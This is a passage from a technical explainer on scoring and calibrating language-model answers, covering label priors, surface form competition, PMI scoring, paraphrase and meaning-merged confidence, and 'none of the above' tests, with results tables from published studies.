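| Class name only | 75.1 | 66.6 | 45.4 | 80.2 | 86.4 |
| Class name, divided by prior | 79.9 | 73.9 | 58.0 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Many words, averaged | 55.5 | 64.5 | 42.4 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| Many words, divided by priors | 81.4 | 81.4 | 60.1 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| Many words, filtered and divided by priors | 84.8 | 82.2 | 61.6 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

On the three topic datasets, adding words without correcting for their priors made the model worse, by almost 20 points on AG's News. With the correction, the extra words helped, especially on DBPedia. On the two review datasets, nearly all of the improvement came from dividing the probability of a single word per class by its prior. Positive and negative sentiment may need fewer words than a topic such as science.

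That result bears on the large gains reported for Yuan 1.0, a Chinese language model with 245 billion parameters. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) expanded each label into five synonyms to make the result depend less on any single word. It also divided the label probabilities by those the model gave for an empty or "N/A" input, as in contextual calibration. The table gives accuracy in percent, with no demonstrations in the prompt.

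| Task | Original | With synonyms and bias correction |
|---|---|---|
| Eprstmt (product reviews, 2 classes) | 54.3 | 86.9 |
| Csldcp (scientific subjects, 67 classes) | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| Tnews (news topics, 15 classes) | 53.3 | 57.2 |

The original model did little better than guessing on the product reviews, and the synonyms and the bias correction together added more than 32 points. Wu and colleagues do not report the effect of either change alone, so the share due to the synonyms is unknown. If Yuan behaved like RoBERTa, most of the gain on the reviews came from the bias correction, but the two models are very different.

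All of these results on many-word verbalizers measure accuracy. In the example with "terrible" and "awful", dividing by the priors produced the right answer, but the procedure does not ensure that 0.80 is the right confidence.

### Arbitrary and reversed words

The meaning of label words can affect how quickly a model learns a task from examples. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) tested this on the text-implication task RTE with ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T0, which were trained on the examples rather than given them in a prompt. The models learned fastest with "yes" and "no", more slowly with near-equivalents such as "agree" and "disagree", and much more slowly with reversed words or arbitrary ones such as "cat" and "dog". After 32 examples, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points.

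The label words mattered more than the instruction. T0 often learned faster from an irrelevant question (whether the paragraph started with "the") with the answers "yes" and "no" than from the right question with the answers "cat" and "dog".

In small models, demonstrations in a prompt are even less effective at overriding a word's meaning, as might be expected given that they leave the model's parameters unchanged. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open-weight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters demonstrations with systematically inverted labels. The models' rate of correct answers under the inverted meanings was exactly zero on all eight tasks. The demonstrations did shift some answers towards the inverted labels, but only with a loss of accuracy.

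*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared sizes within several model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and found that large models could follow flipped labels while small ones ignored them. The ability to learn unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" also appeared mainly in larger models. Instruction tuning improved models' ability to learn a new meaning for a word, but it strengthened their use of the ordinary meaning more.

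Increasing model size may not remove the conflict entirely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that performance typically levelled off when the labels contradicted what the model had learned in training. Extra instructions helped, but none that the researchers tried fully solved the problem. Arbitrary labels are easier than reversed ones because the model has no opposing meaning to overcome. Even the 7-billion-parameter Llama that Yu and Ananiadou studied could use "foo" and "bar" well as labels.

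A reversed verbalizer makes confidence hard to interpret. For a clearly favourable review, the demonstrations may push the model towards "negative" while the meaning of the words pushes it towards "positive". These effects can cancel and leave confidence near 0.5, even though the review is unambiguous.

The ECE also depends on which mapping counts as correct. Suppose a model ignores the reversal. For each of 100 reviews, it gives one of the two words a probability of 0.90, and the ordinary meaning of that word is right for 90 of them. The model is 90% accurate with an ECE of zero if its answers are scored by the words' ordinary meanings, but 10% accurate with an ECE of 0.80 if they are scored by the reversed mapping in the prompt.

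## Several wordings of one answer: the whirlpool bath question

A verbalizer gives each class fixed label words, but many multiple-choice tests have new options for every question. A model's answer may be right but worded differently from the option on the test. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model given the question without the options is more likely to produce "Bathtub".

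### How an unlisted wording takes probability

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call it surface form competition when different strings for the same concept share a limited amount of probability.

In the invented numbers below, the right concept holds 60% of the probability, but its listed wording holds only 2%.

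| Option | Probability of the listed wording | Probability of all its wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.020 | 0.600 |
| Puddle | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Cup | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Coffee cup | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The rest of the probability goes to answers that match none of the options, such as "I don't know". "Puddle" wins under full-string scoring. Renormalising over the four listed strings gives "Puddle" a confidence of 0.50 and "Whirlpool bath" 0.33. If the experimenter could count every wording, "Whirlpool bath" would win with a confidence of 0.600/0.652, or 0.92.

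The ranking goes wrong because the options lose different proportions of their probability to other wordings. "Whirlpool bath" holds one thirtieth of its concept's total, while "Puddle" holds three quarters. If every listed wording held the same fraction, renormalising would restore the right proportions. Full-string scoring favours options that have few synonyms or that appear in their most common wording.

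Competition can also distort confidence when the answer is right. If "Whirlpool bath" had a probability of 0.040 instead of 0.020, it would rank first, but with a confidence of only 0.50.

In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" as the option, "Canada" becomes the more probable string.

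### Dividing by the answer's own probability

The remedy they propose starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the probability of an answer *y* after the question *x* with its probability without the question:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The second equality is Bayes' rule. Since *P*(*x*) is the same for every option, PMI ranks the options the same way as *P*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the question given the answer. The string being scored is always the question, so two wordings of one answer can both score well.

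The difficulty lies in estimating *P*(*y*). GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to judge how probable an isolated phrase is with no text before it, and the researchers found that the estimates varied wildly. They therefore measure the answer's probability after a short phrase *d* that sets up the type of task, usually the end of the prompt. For CommonsenseQA the phrase is "? the answer is:". The result is domain conditional PMI, written here without the logarithm, which does not affect the ranking:

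$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid d)}$$

Contextual calibration also divides by a prior, but for a fixed set of labels, whereas here each question's options have their own priors. Suppose the four options have these probabilities after the domain phrase:

| Option | After the question | After the domain phrase | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.020 | 0.00001 | 2,000 |
| Puddle | 0.030 | 0.00010 | 300 |
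| Cup | 0.008 | 0.00040 | 20 |
| Coffee cup | 0.002 | 0.00010 | 20 |

"Whirlpool bath" now wins easily. To see what the division removes, let *G* be the concept that *y* expresses. The probability of the listed wording is then the concept's probability times the wording's share of it:

$$P(y\mid x)=P(G\mid x)\,P(y\mid G,x)$$

If that share is the same after the question as after the domain phrase, it cancels:

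$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid d)}=\frac{P(G\mid x)}{P(G\mid d)}$$

Dividing by the prior can therefore remove the competition between wordings, but that prior includes the concept's own. The score measures how much the question raises the concept's probability, not how probable the concept is. An answer that suits many questions has a high prior, which lowers its score. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, describe this as a new competition, in which different questions compete for each answer.

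### Where the division helps and where it hurts

Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets, and their main experiments used no demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on six of the test sets. The "phrase only" column shows how often the option with the highest *P*(*y* | *d*) is right when the prompt leaves out the question.

| Test | Chance | Phrase only | Full string | Per-token average | Domain conditional PMI |
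|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

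For this model, domain conditional PMI had the best accuracy on 11 of the 16 sets. The "phrase only" column helps explain the large differences between tests. On OpenBookQA, the option that is most probable without the question is right only 10.6% of the time, less than half the rate of random guessing, so dividing by the prior removes a preference that is usually wrong. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the same preference is right far more often than chance, so dividing by the prior discards useful evidence.

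The researchers' own reading of the questions fits this. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, such as a textbook sentence about how clouds form. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, which tend to be on topic but strange. A strange ending has a low prior, and dividing by that prior cancels the penalty for strangeness. Averaging per token worked far better on HellaSwag. COPA fits this explanation less well, because its prior was slightly better than chance at picking the right answer and the division still helped.

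This pattern also makes the cause of the gains uncertain. The right options on OpenBookQA may be rare wordings of common ideas, as in the bath question, or the people who wrote the test may have filled the wrong options with common words. The division would help just as much in either case, so the two explanations can't be told apart by accuracy alone.

### Reversing the question to remove the competition

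Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, in which each item links a cause to an effect, to try to isolate the competition. One item begins "The bar closed because", and the model must choose between "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They reversed the items so that the options came first, as in "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each beginning. The same string is scored both times, so different wordings of the answer cannot compete.

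Reversing this item made the score much less sensitive to wording. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and the nearly identical "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In the reversed order, the log-probability of the bar closing was almost the same after either time, at about −12.

The results across the whole test are weaker. The table averages accuracy over the four GPT-2 and four GPT-3 models.

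| Version of COPA and scoring method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, full string | 71.9% |
| Reversed, any of the three methods | 72.7% |
| Original, domain conditional PMI | 74.8% |

The researchers conclude that surface form competition is the main reason full-string scoring and per-token averaging do worse than domain conditional PMI. But reversing the items closed only about a quarter of the gap between the full-string score and PMI. On the largest GPT-3, reversal lowered full-string accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%. The researchers suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural. If so, the reversal changed the quality of the prompt as well as the competition.

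On the reversed items, full-string scoring, per-token averaging and domain conditional PMI gave identical results. The same continuation follows both options, so dividing by its length or prior cannot change which option wins. The agreement is therefore not evidence about competition.

### Why the score is not a probability

A quotient of 2,000 for "Whirlpool bath" means that the question made the string 2,000 times more likely. It is not an estimate of how often such answers are right, so it cannot be statistically calibrated or miscalibrated.

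Turning the quotients into a probability distribution over all answers would mean dividing each quotient by the sum of the quotients for every possible string. Wiegreffe and colleagues think this would take far too much computation. They also consider it unreliable, because language models estimate the probabilities of very unlikely tokens poorly.

Rescaling over the four listed options gives "Whirlpool bath" 2,000/2,340, or 0.85. As with label priors, this is sound only if the options are equally likely to be correct before anyone reads the question, and the "phrase only" results show that they may not be. On HellaSwag, the probability a model gives an option without the question partly predicts whether that option is correct.

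The result also depends on the domain phrase. If another phrase gave "Whirlpool bath" a prior of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, that answer's quotient would fall to 200. "Puddle" would then rank first, with a rescaled confidence of 300/540, or 0.56.

An experimenter could rescale the scores, fit a temperature on questions with known answers and measure the ECE. A low ECE would apply to the whole procedure, including the domain phrase and the fitted temperature. Holtzman and colleagues report only accuracy, so their gains do not show whether rescaled scores would be better calibrated than ordinary renormalised probabilities.

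### An upper limit on the competition

Wiegreffe and colleagues object that earlier work had judged corrections by accuracy without measuring the competition itself. They define the amount of competition as the probability that belongs to the listed concepts but falls on unlisted wordings. If *G*ₗ is the set of all strings that express option *l*, it is

$$\text{SFC}(x)=\sum_{l}\bigl(P(G_l\mid x)-P(l\mid x)\bigr)$$

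In the bath example this is 0.652 − 0.060, or 0.592. Nobody can list every wording of a real answer, so the researchers calculate an upper limit instead. Let *M* be the total raw probability of the listed options, as it was for label tokens earlier. The unlisted wordings cannot hold more than the remaining probability:

$$0\le\text{SFC}(x)\le 1-M$$

Competition cannot have changed the answer if 1 − *M* is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, so that *M* is 0.90. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", the total for "Puddle" would be only 0.45. In the earlier example, 1 − *M* is 0.94 and the gap is 0.01, so competition could have changed the answer.

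The researchers then raised *M* by showing the model the options. They tested six models with up to eight demonstrations on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU. One prompt contained only the question, and another added the options as a list of phrases. For a third, they gave each option a letter and scored the letters. The table gives results in percent for CommonsenseQA with one demonstration. The first three models are base models, and the others had further training on instructions.

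| Model | *M*, question only | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI | *M*, lettered options | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie (about 6.7B) | 2 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 99 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| OPT 30B | 2 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 97 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-3 davinci (about 175B) | 5 | 63.5 | 68.6 | 98 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 6 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 98 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11B) | 10 | 69.0 | 75.2 | 100 | 86.8 | 68.0 |
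| text-davinci-003 | 14 | 71.4 | 75.2 | 100 | 79.4 | 77.0 |

Lettered options almost eliminated the probability that every model assigned outside the listed answers, but their effect on accuracy varied. OPT 30B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to below the 20% expected by chance, while FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 improved. FLAN-T5's result calls for some caution because its training data included CommonsenseQA.

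The limit on competition also ruled out an effect on far more answers when the prompt included lettered options. For davinci, the share rose from 1.8% with the question alone to 87.7% with lettered options. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the share with lettered options was at least 98% on each of the three tests.

Another experiment on MMLU shows why the probability on the options (*M*) and accuracy can change separately. Showing the options without the question raised *M* from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Adding the question raised *M* by only about three more points but accuracy by about 12. The model mainly gets the strings to use from the list of options, and the question mainly changes how it divides the probability among them.

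Dividing by the prior nearly always raised accuracy when the options were hidden, as Holtzman and colleagues had found, but usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models when the options were visible. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend domain conditional PMI with hidden options for base models, and lettered options without the division for instruction-tuned models.

Their results show that accuracy is a poor measure of surface form competition, but not that the competition is harmless when the options are hidden. The upper limit is very loose in that case, because the missing probability could belong to synonyms, wrong answers or replies such as "I don't know". Adding letters also requires the model to connect its answer to a symbol, which weaker base models may be unable to do. A fall in accuracy could therefore hide a benefit from removing the competition.

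These experiments did not measure calibration either. A high *M* means that renormalising changes the probabilities very little, but a model can put all its probability on the listed options and still be overconfident in the wrong one.

### Adding up paraphrases of each option

An experimenter can also try to recover the missing probability by adding up several wordings of each option. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, did this by translating each option into German and back into English. They kept the five most frequent distinct results and added their probabilities:

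$$P(y)=\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{para}(y)}P(q\mid x)$$

They then divided each total by the sum of the totals for all the options. Unlike the PMI quotients, these totals are still sums of probabilities, so an ECE computed from them has its usual meaning.

One of their questions asks for the best description of Addison, who practises for months before a driving test. The right option, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. Two other paraphrases, "dedication" and "commitment", had 0.39 and 0.11. The four values add up to 1.48, so they can't be the raw probabilities of four different answers to the same prompt. The researchers may have renormalised each wording separately against the other options. The example shows how sensitive the model is to wording, but not how much total probability it assigns to the concept.

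Most of the tests used UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model trained further on many question-answering datasets. The table compares the ECE with no correction, with paraphrases, and with temperature scaling instead of paraphrases. All the models had already been trained further to separate right options from wrong ones.

| Model and test | No correction | Paraphrases | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
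| UnifiedQA 3B, multiple choice | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| UnifiedQA 3B, harder exam questions | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.075 |
| UnifiedQA 11B, multiple choice | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| UnifiedQA 11B, harder exam questions | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| BART (0.4B), multiple choice | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| GPT-2 large (0.7B), multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.104 | 0.067 |

Paraphrases lowered the ECE in five of the six cases, though usually by less than adjusting the temperature did. Accuracy changed little; the largest loss was 1.4 points, for GPT-2. When the 3-billion-parameter model found answers in a passage instead of choosing from a list, paraphrases did not change its ECE of 0.114. More paraphrases generally helped, but the benefit was slight beyond about ten.

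These ECEs include every candidate answer, not just the one the model ranks first, so they are not comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues.

One likely reason for the modest gains is that the prompts already listed the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that a T5 model trained on question answering produces one of the listed options 99.4% of the time on OpenBookQA. That would leave little probability on other wordings for the paraphrases to recover. Paraphrases may help more when the model does not see the options, but these experiments did not test that.

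Automatic paraphrases can also introduce errors. "Commitment" is related to "devoted", but it doesn't answer a question that calls for an adjective. If two options are close in meaning, such as "Cup" and "Coffee cup", the same paraphrase could count towards both.

### Sampling answers and merging those that mean the same

No list of paraphrases is complete. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the need for one by letting the model answer freely and grouping its answers afterwards. They define a function *B*ₓ that assigns each possible reply *z* to a meaning *k*. The probability of a meaning is then the total probability of all the replies that express it:

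$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}P(z\mid x)$$

The merged distribution groups a model's replies by meaning. A model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and all three count towards the same meaning. The meaning with the highest total is the model's answer, and that total is its confidence. An experimenter can then compare confidence with accuracy in the usual way.

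The sum covers too many strings to calculate exactly, so the researchers estimated it by sampling. They gave the model five demonstrations and drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then counted how many replies had each meaning. For factual questions, another language model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether two answers were equivalent, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". For mathematics questions, the researchers compared the final answers directly.

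Of 50 replies to the bath question, 23 might be "Bathtub", six "A bathtub" and one "Whirlpool bath". Merging these gives 30 out of 50, a confidence of 0.60. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.07, so the confidence for any single question is approximate.

The team tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, on open-ended questions from two trivia and two mathematics datasets. For short answers, the main difference was between base and instruction-tuned models.

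| Model type | Answer in a word or phrase | Answer in a full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Reliably well calibrated | Reliably well calibrated |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

A sentence can express the same answer in many more ways than a phrase can. Results for the two were still similar, so the extra variety did little harm to base models' calibration once the researchers had merged the wordings. Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy.

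A comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the type of further training affects calibration. The base version and a version further trained to imitate sample replies had both been trained only to predict the next token. They were better calibrated than the third version, which had the same imitation training followed by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

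Nakkiran and colleagues explain why next-token training should calibrate a model's confidence in meanings as well as in tokens. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its main answer to certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would improve its predictions of the training text. Training should make this improvement if the model can tell, before its first token, how its replies will divide among meanings. They prove that a model's confidence in meanings is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. Partial proofs and their experiments support the claim that ordinary training reaches this point, but it remains a conjecture.

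The explanation also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. The researchers expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text often gives the wrong answer.

Sampling does not require log-probabilities, so an experimenter can use it with commercial models that do not return them. However, it takes 50 replies per question, and most commercial models have had the kinds of further training that often made the tested models overconfident.

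The merged confidence also depends on how finely *B*ₓ separates meanings. A bathtub and a whirlpool bath are the same answer for someone who wants to get under water, and that answer has a confidence of 0.60. If the person is ordering bathroom fittings, they are different products, and the confidence in "whirlpool bath" from the same 50 replies is 0.02.

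## Lettered options, default formats and "none of the above": Anthropic's 2022 study

Listing the answer options in the prompt mostly prevents different wordings of the same answer from competing for probability. Kadavath and colleagues listed the options in their 2022 study, which other researchers often cite for the claim that large language models are well calibrated. In the abstract, they make that claim only for questions "provided in the right format". They tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, and their comparisons show how much the format affects calibration.

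### The lettered prompt and the default one

In the study's preferred layout, the question about Port of Spain would look like this:

```
Question: Port of Spain is the capital of which country?
Choices:
 (A) Barbados
 (B) Jamaica
 (C) Trinidad and Tobago
 (D) Saint Lucia
Answer:
```

Much of the study used BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests whose default layout has no letters:

```
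Question: Port of Spain is the capital of which country?
choice: Barbados
choice: Jamaica
choice: Trinidad and Tobago
choice: Saint Lucia
Answer:
```

Here the model has to write out the whole answer.

Kadavath and colleagues give two reasons why the lettered layout should help. First, the model sees the options before it chooses. If it didn't, they would expect competition between wordings to spoil its calibration. Second, each option corresponds to a single token, so its length and wording cannot affect its score.

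Both layouts show the options, so comparing them tests only the second reason. The first is an expectation that this study doesn't test, although it fits the results of Wiegreffe and colleagues on how much probability falls outside the options when the prompt doesn't show them.

### Three comparisons on BIG-bench

| Change to the prompt | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|
| Lettered options instead of the default layout | Better |
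| Five demonstrations instead of none | Better |
| "None of the above" in place of one option | Worse |

Kadavath and colleagues plot these results as curves without printing the values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. Calibration also improved with model size in almost all cases. It did not depend noticeably on accuracy, and the models were not best calibrated on the tasks they did well on.

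Demonstrations helped calibration here, but Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA models became much worse calibrated on some question-answering tests after the first demonstration. Those demonstrations included written explanations, whereas in the lettered format the model answers directly. A model may be more confident in an option after writing an argument for it, which could explain part of the difference.

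In the lettered format, large models were also well calibrated on some difficult tests, including LogiQA, a set of logic problems, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. But the main BIG-bench chart combines all the multiple-choice tasks, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. An appendix shows fairly bad calibration on several large tasks.

### Charts and ECEs that count different predictions

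The study's calibration charts include the probability of every option, while its ECEs count only first choices. The difference can be large. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, giving its first choice a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, and its first choice is right 70 times.

| Predictions included | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 first choices | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
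| 300 other options | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.15 for first choices alone but 0.075 for all 400 options. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that counting only first choices gives a larger ECE, so their summary number is the stricter of the two.

The study sorts predictions into ten bins of equal count, so no bin is too small to be reliable, but a bin can cover a wide range of probabilities where predictions are sparse, as happens at the high end of the charts. At most one option per question can have a probability above 0.5, so with four options, no more than a quarter of the predictions can be that high. Two or three bins therefore cover all the confident answers, which are the ones a user is most likely to act on.

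### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

A model choosing from a list only has to compare the options, so it can give a wrong answer a high probability because the others are worse. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above" to test whether their models could judge each option separately.

On MMLU, this meant replacing option (D) with "none of the above". In the Port of Spain question, (C) would still be right. Where (D) had been right, "none of the above" became the right answer. This would happen in about a quarter of the questions if right answers were spread evenly over the letters.

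Accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced an ordinary answer as option (D). The 52-billion-parameter model was strongly biased against "none of the above", and its probabilities for (D) became much worse calibrated. For example, if "none of the above" is correct 25% of the time but a model gives it an average probability of 0.10, the model is underconfident in that option by 0.15, and the other three options together receive 0.15 too much.

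The bias was present with five demonstrations, and using 20 did not improve performance. The longer prompts should have made it clear that "none of the above" could be right. If it is right in a quarter of cases, the chance that random demonstrations include no such case is 24% with five demonstrations and 0.3% with 20.

The bias may come from a fixed tendency to assign the phrase "none of the above" too little probability, which a bias correction could remove. Alternatively, the model may be unable to detect when the right answer is missing, in which case a correction would make it choose "none of the above" more often but not on the right questions. The AUROC of the option's probability would help distinguish these explanations, because a fixed tendency doesn't change how the questions rank by that probability.

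Some of the lost accuracy may also come from questions that don't suit the replacement. Kadavath and colleagues considered it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU, but Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, disagree. One question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed its basic structure. If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes a tempting answer. Using GPT-4o's labels, they judged the replacement suitable for an average of 73% of questions in science and mathematics subjects but only 50% in the social sciences. These percentages are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 72% of a sample.

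### Judging one answer as true or false

Kadavath and colleagues had more success when they asked about one proposed answer at a time:

```
Question: Port of Spain is the capital of which country?
Proposed Answer: Jamaica
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The study presented each question twice, once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. On BIG-bench, the largest model was well calibrated except near probabilities of 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It could therefore judge an answer without seeing the alternatives, so a general inability to reject wrong answers is less likely to explain its trouble with "none of the above".

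Half of the proposed answers in this test were true, and the calibration may not carry over to a different mix. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.80, and this is well calibrated when half of the proposals are true. If someone instead proposes all four options of each question in turn, only a quarter of the proposals are true. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence then justifies a probability of 0.57.

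The format also worked less well when the model judged its own answers. Without demonstrations, its probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Demonstrations mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC.

The experiments support the claim that large base models of 2022 gave well-calibrated probabilities when they chose between visible, lettered options or judged proposed answers in a balanced true-or-false test. They do not show that models are well calibrated regardless of format. Changing the text of one option harmed calibration on MMLU, and a version trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated until the researchers applied a temperature of 2.5.

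### "None of the above" in newer models

Later researchers have usually replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in every question, so that this option is always correct. Tam and colleagues did this with 28 models on the MMLU questions they considered suitable, and let the models reason in writing before answering. Even without the unsuitable questions, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, accuracy was 67.4%.

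The drop varies greatly between models. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used the phrase "None of the other answers" and no demonstrations. The table gives some of the paper's results on the English MMLU, as percent accuracy.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
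| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |

The first two had the smallest relative losses. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using 68 medical questions that a clinician had checked. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

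Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models recall memorised answers instead of reasoning. But GPT-3.5's 9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding the phrase. The researchers suggest that the phrase is seldom the right answer in the exam questions models see during training. Conversely, a model that always chose the phrase would score 100% on this test without any knowledge of the subject. Scores therefore depend on both a model's knowledge and its tendency to choose the phrase.

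Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was incorrect.

A fairer test mixes questions with and without a right answer, as the 2022 study did. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked models about long passages, included "none of these" among the options and removed the right answer from 40% of the questions. They turned extended reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. The last column, calculated from the paper's two error rates, shows how often each model chose "none of these".

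| Model | Chose another option when "none" was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong | Chose "none" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12% | 27% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 18% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 11% | 26% |

The bias against "none of the above" that Kadavath and colleagues found persists in Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, but the two strongest Gemini models choose that option too often. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both choose it about as often as they should, but Qwen2.5-7B makes many more mistakes, both choosing it when another answer is correct and failing to choose it when it is correct. A bias correction would not fix these mistakes, because the model's overall rate of choosing the option is already about right.

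How the prompt offers "none of the above" also matters. When Eltahir and colleagues allowed "none" in the instructions instead of listing it as an option, Qwen3-8B wrongly chose an answer on 97.5% of the questions with no correct answer, compared with 45.7% when "none" was listed. The option's wording can also affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. The model's accuracy was 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above".

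These tests mostly measure answers rather than confidence, but two results suggest that confidence falls much less than accuracy. Tam and colleagues found that when "none of the above" was made the right answer, GPT-4o mini's average confidence fell by only 0.03, while its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 48.7%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the model gave its confidence without written reasoning. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. The model strongly favored well-known names over a correct "None of the Above" and was right only 3.2% of the time, with a reported confidence of 0.53.

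## Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question does not change the right answer, but it may change which option a language model chooses or how confident the model is in the same choice. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. They used letter scoring for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not return probabilities, so they took the first token it generated as its answer.

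### Moving every right answer to one letter

In one experiment, researchers moved the right answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. The table shows accuracy in percent, with no demonstrations in the prompt.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
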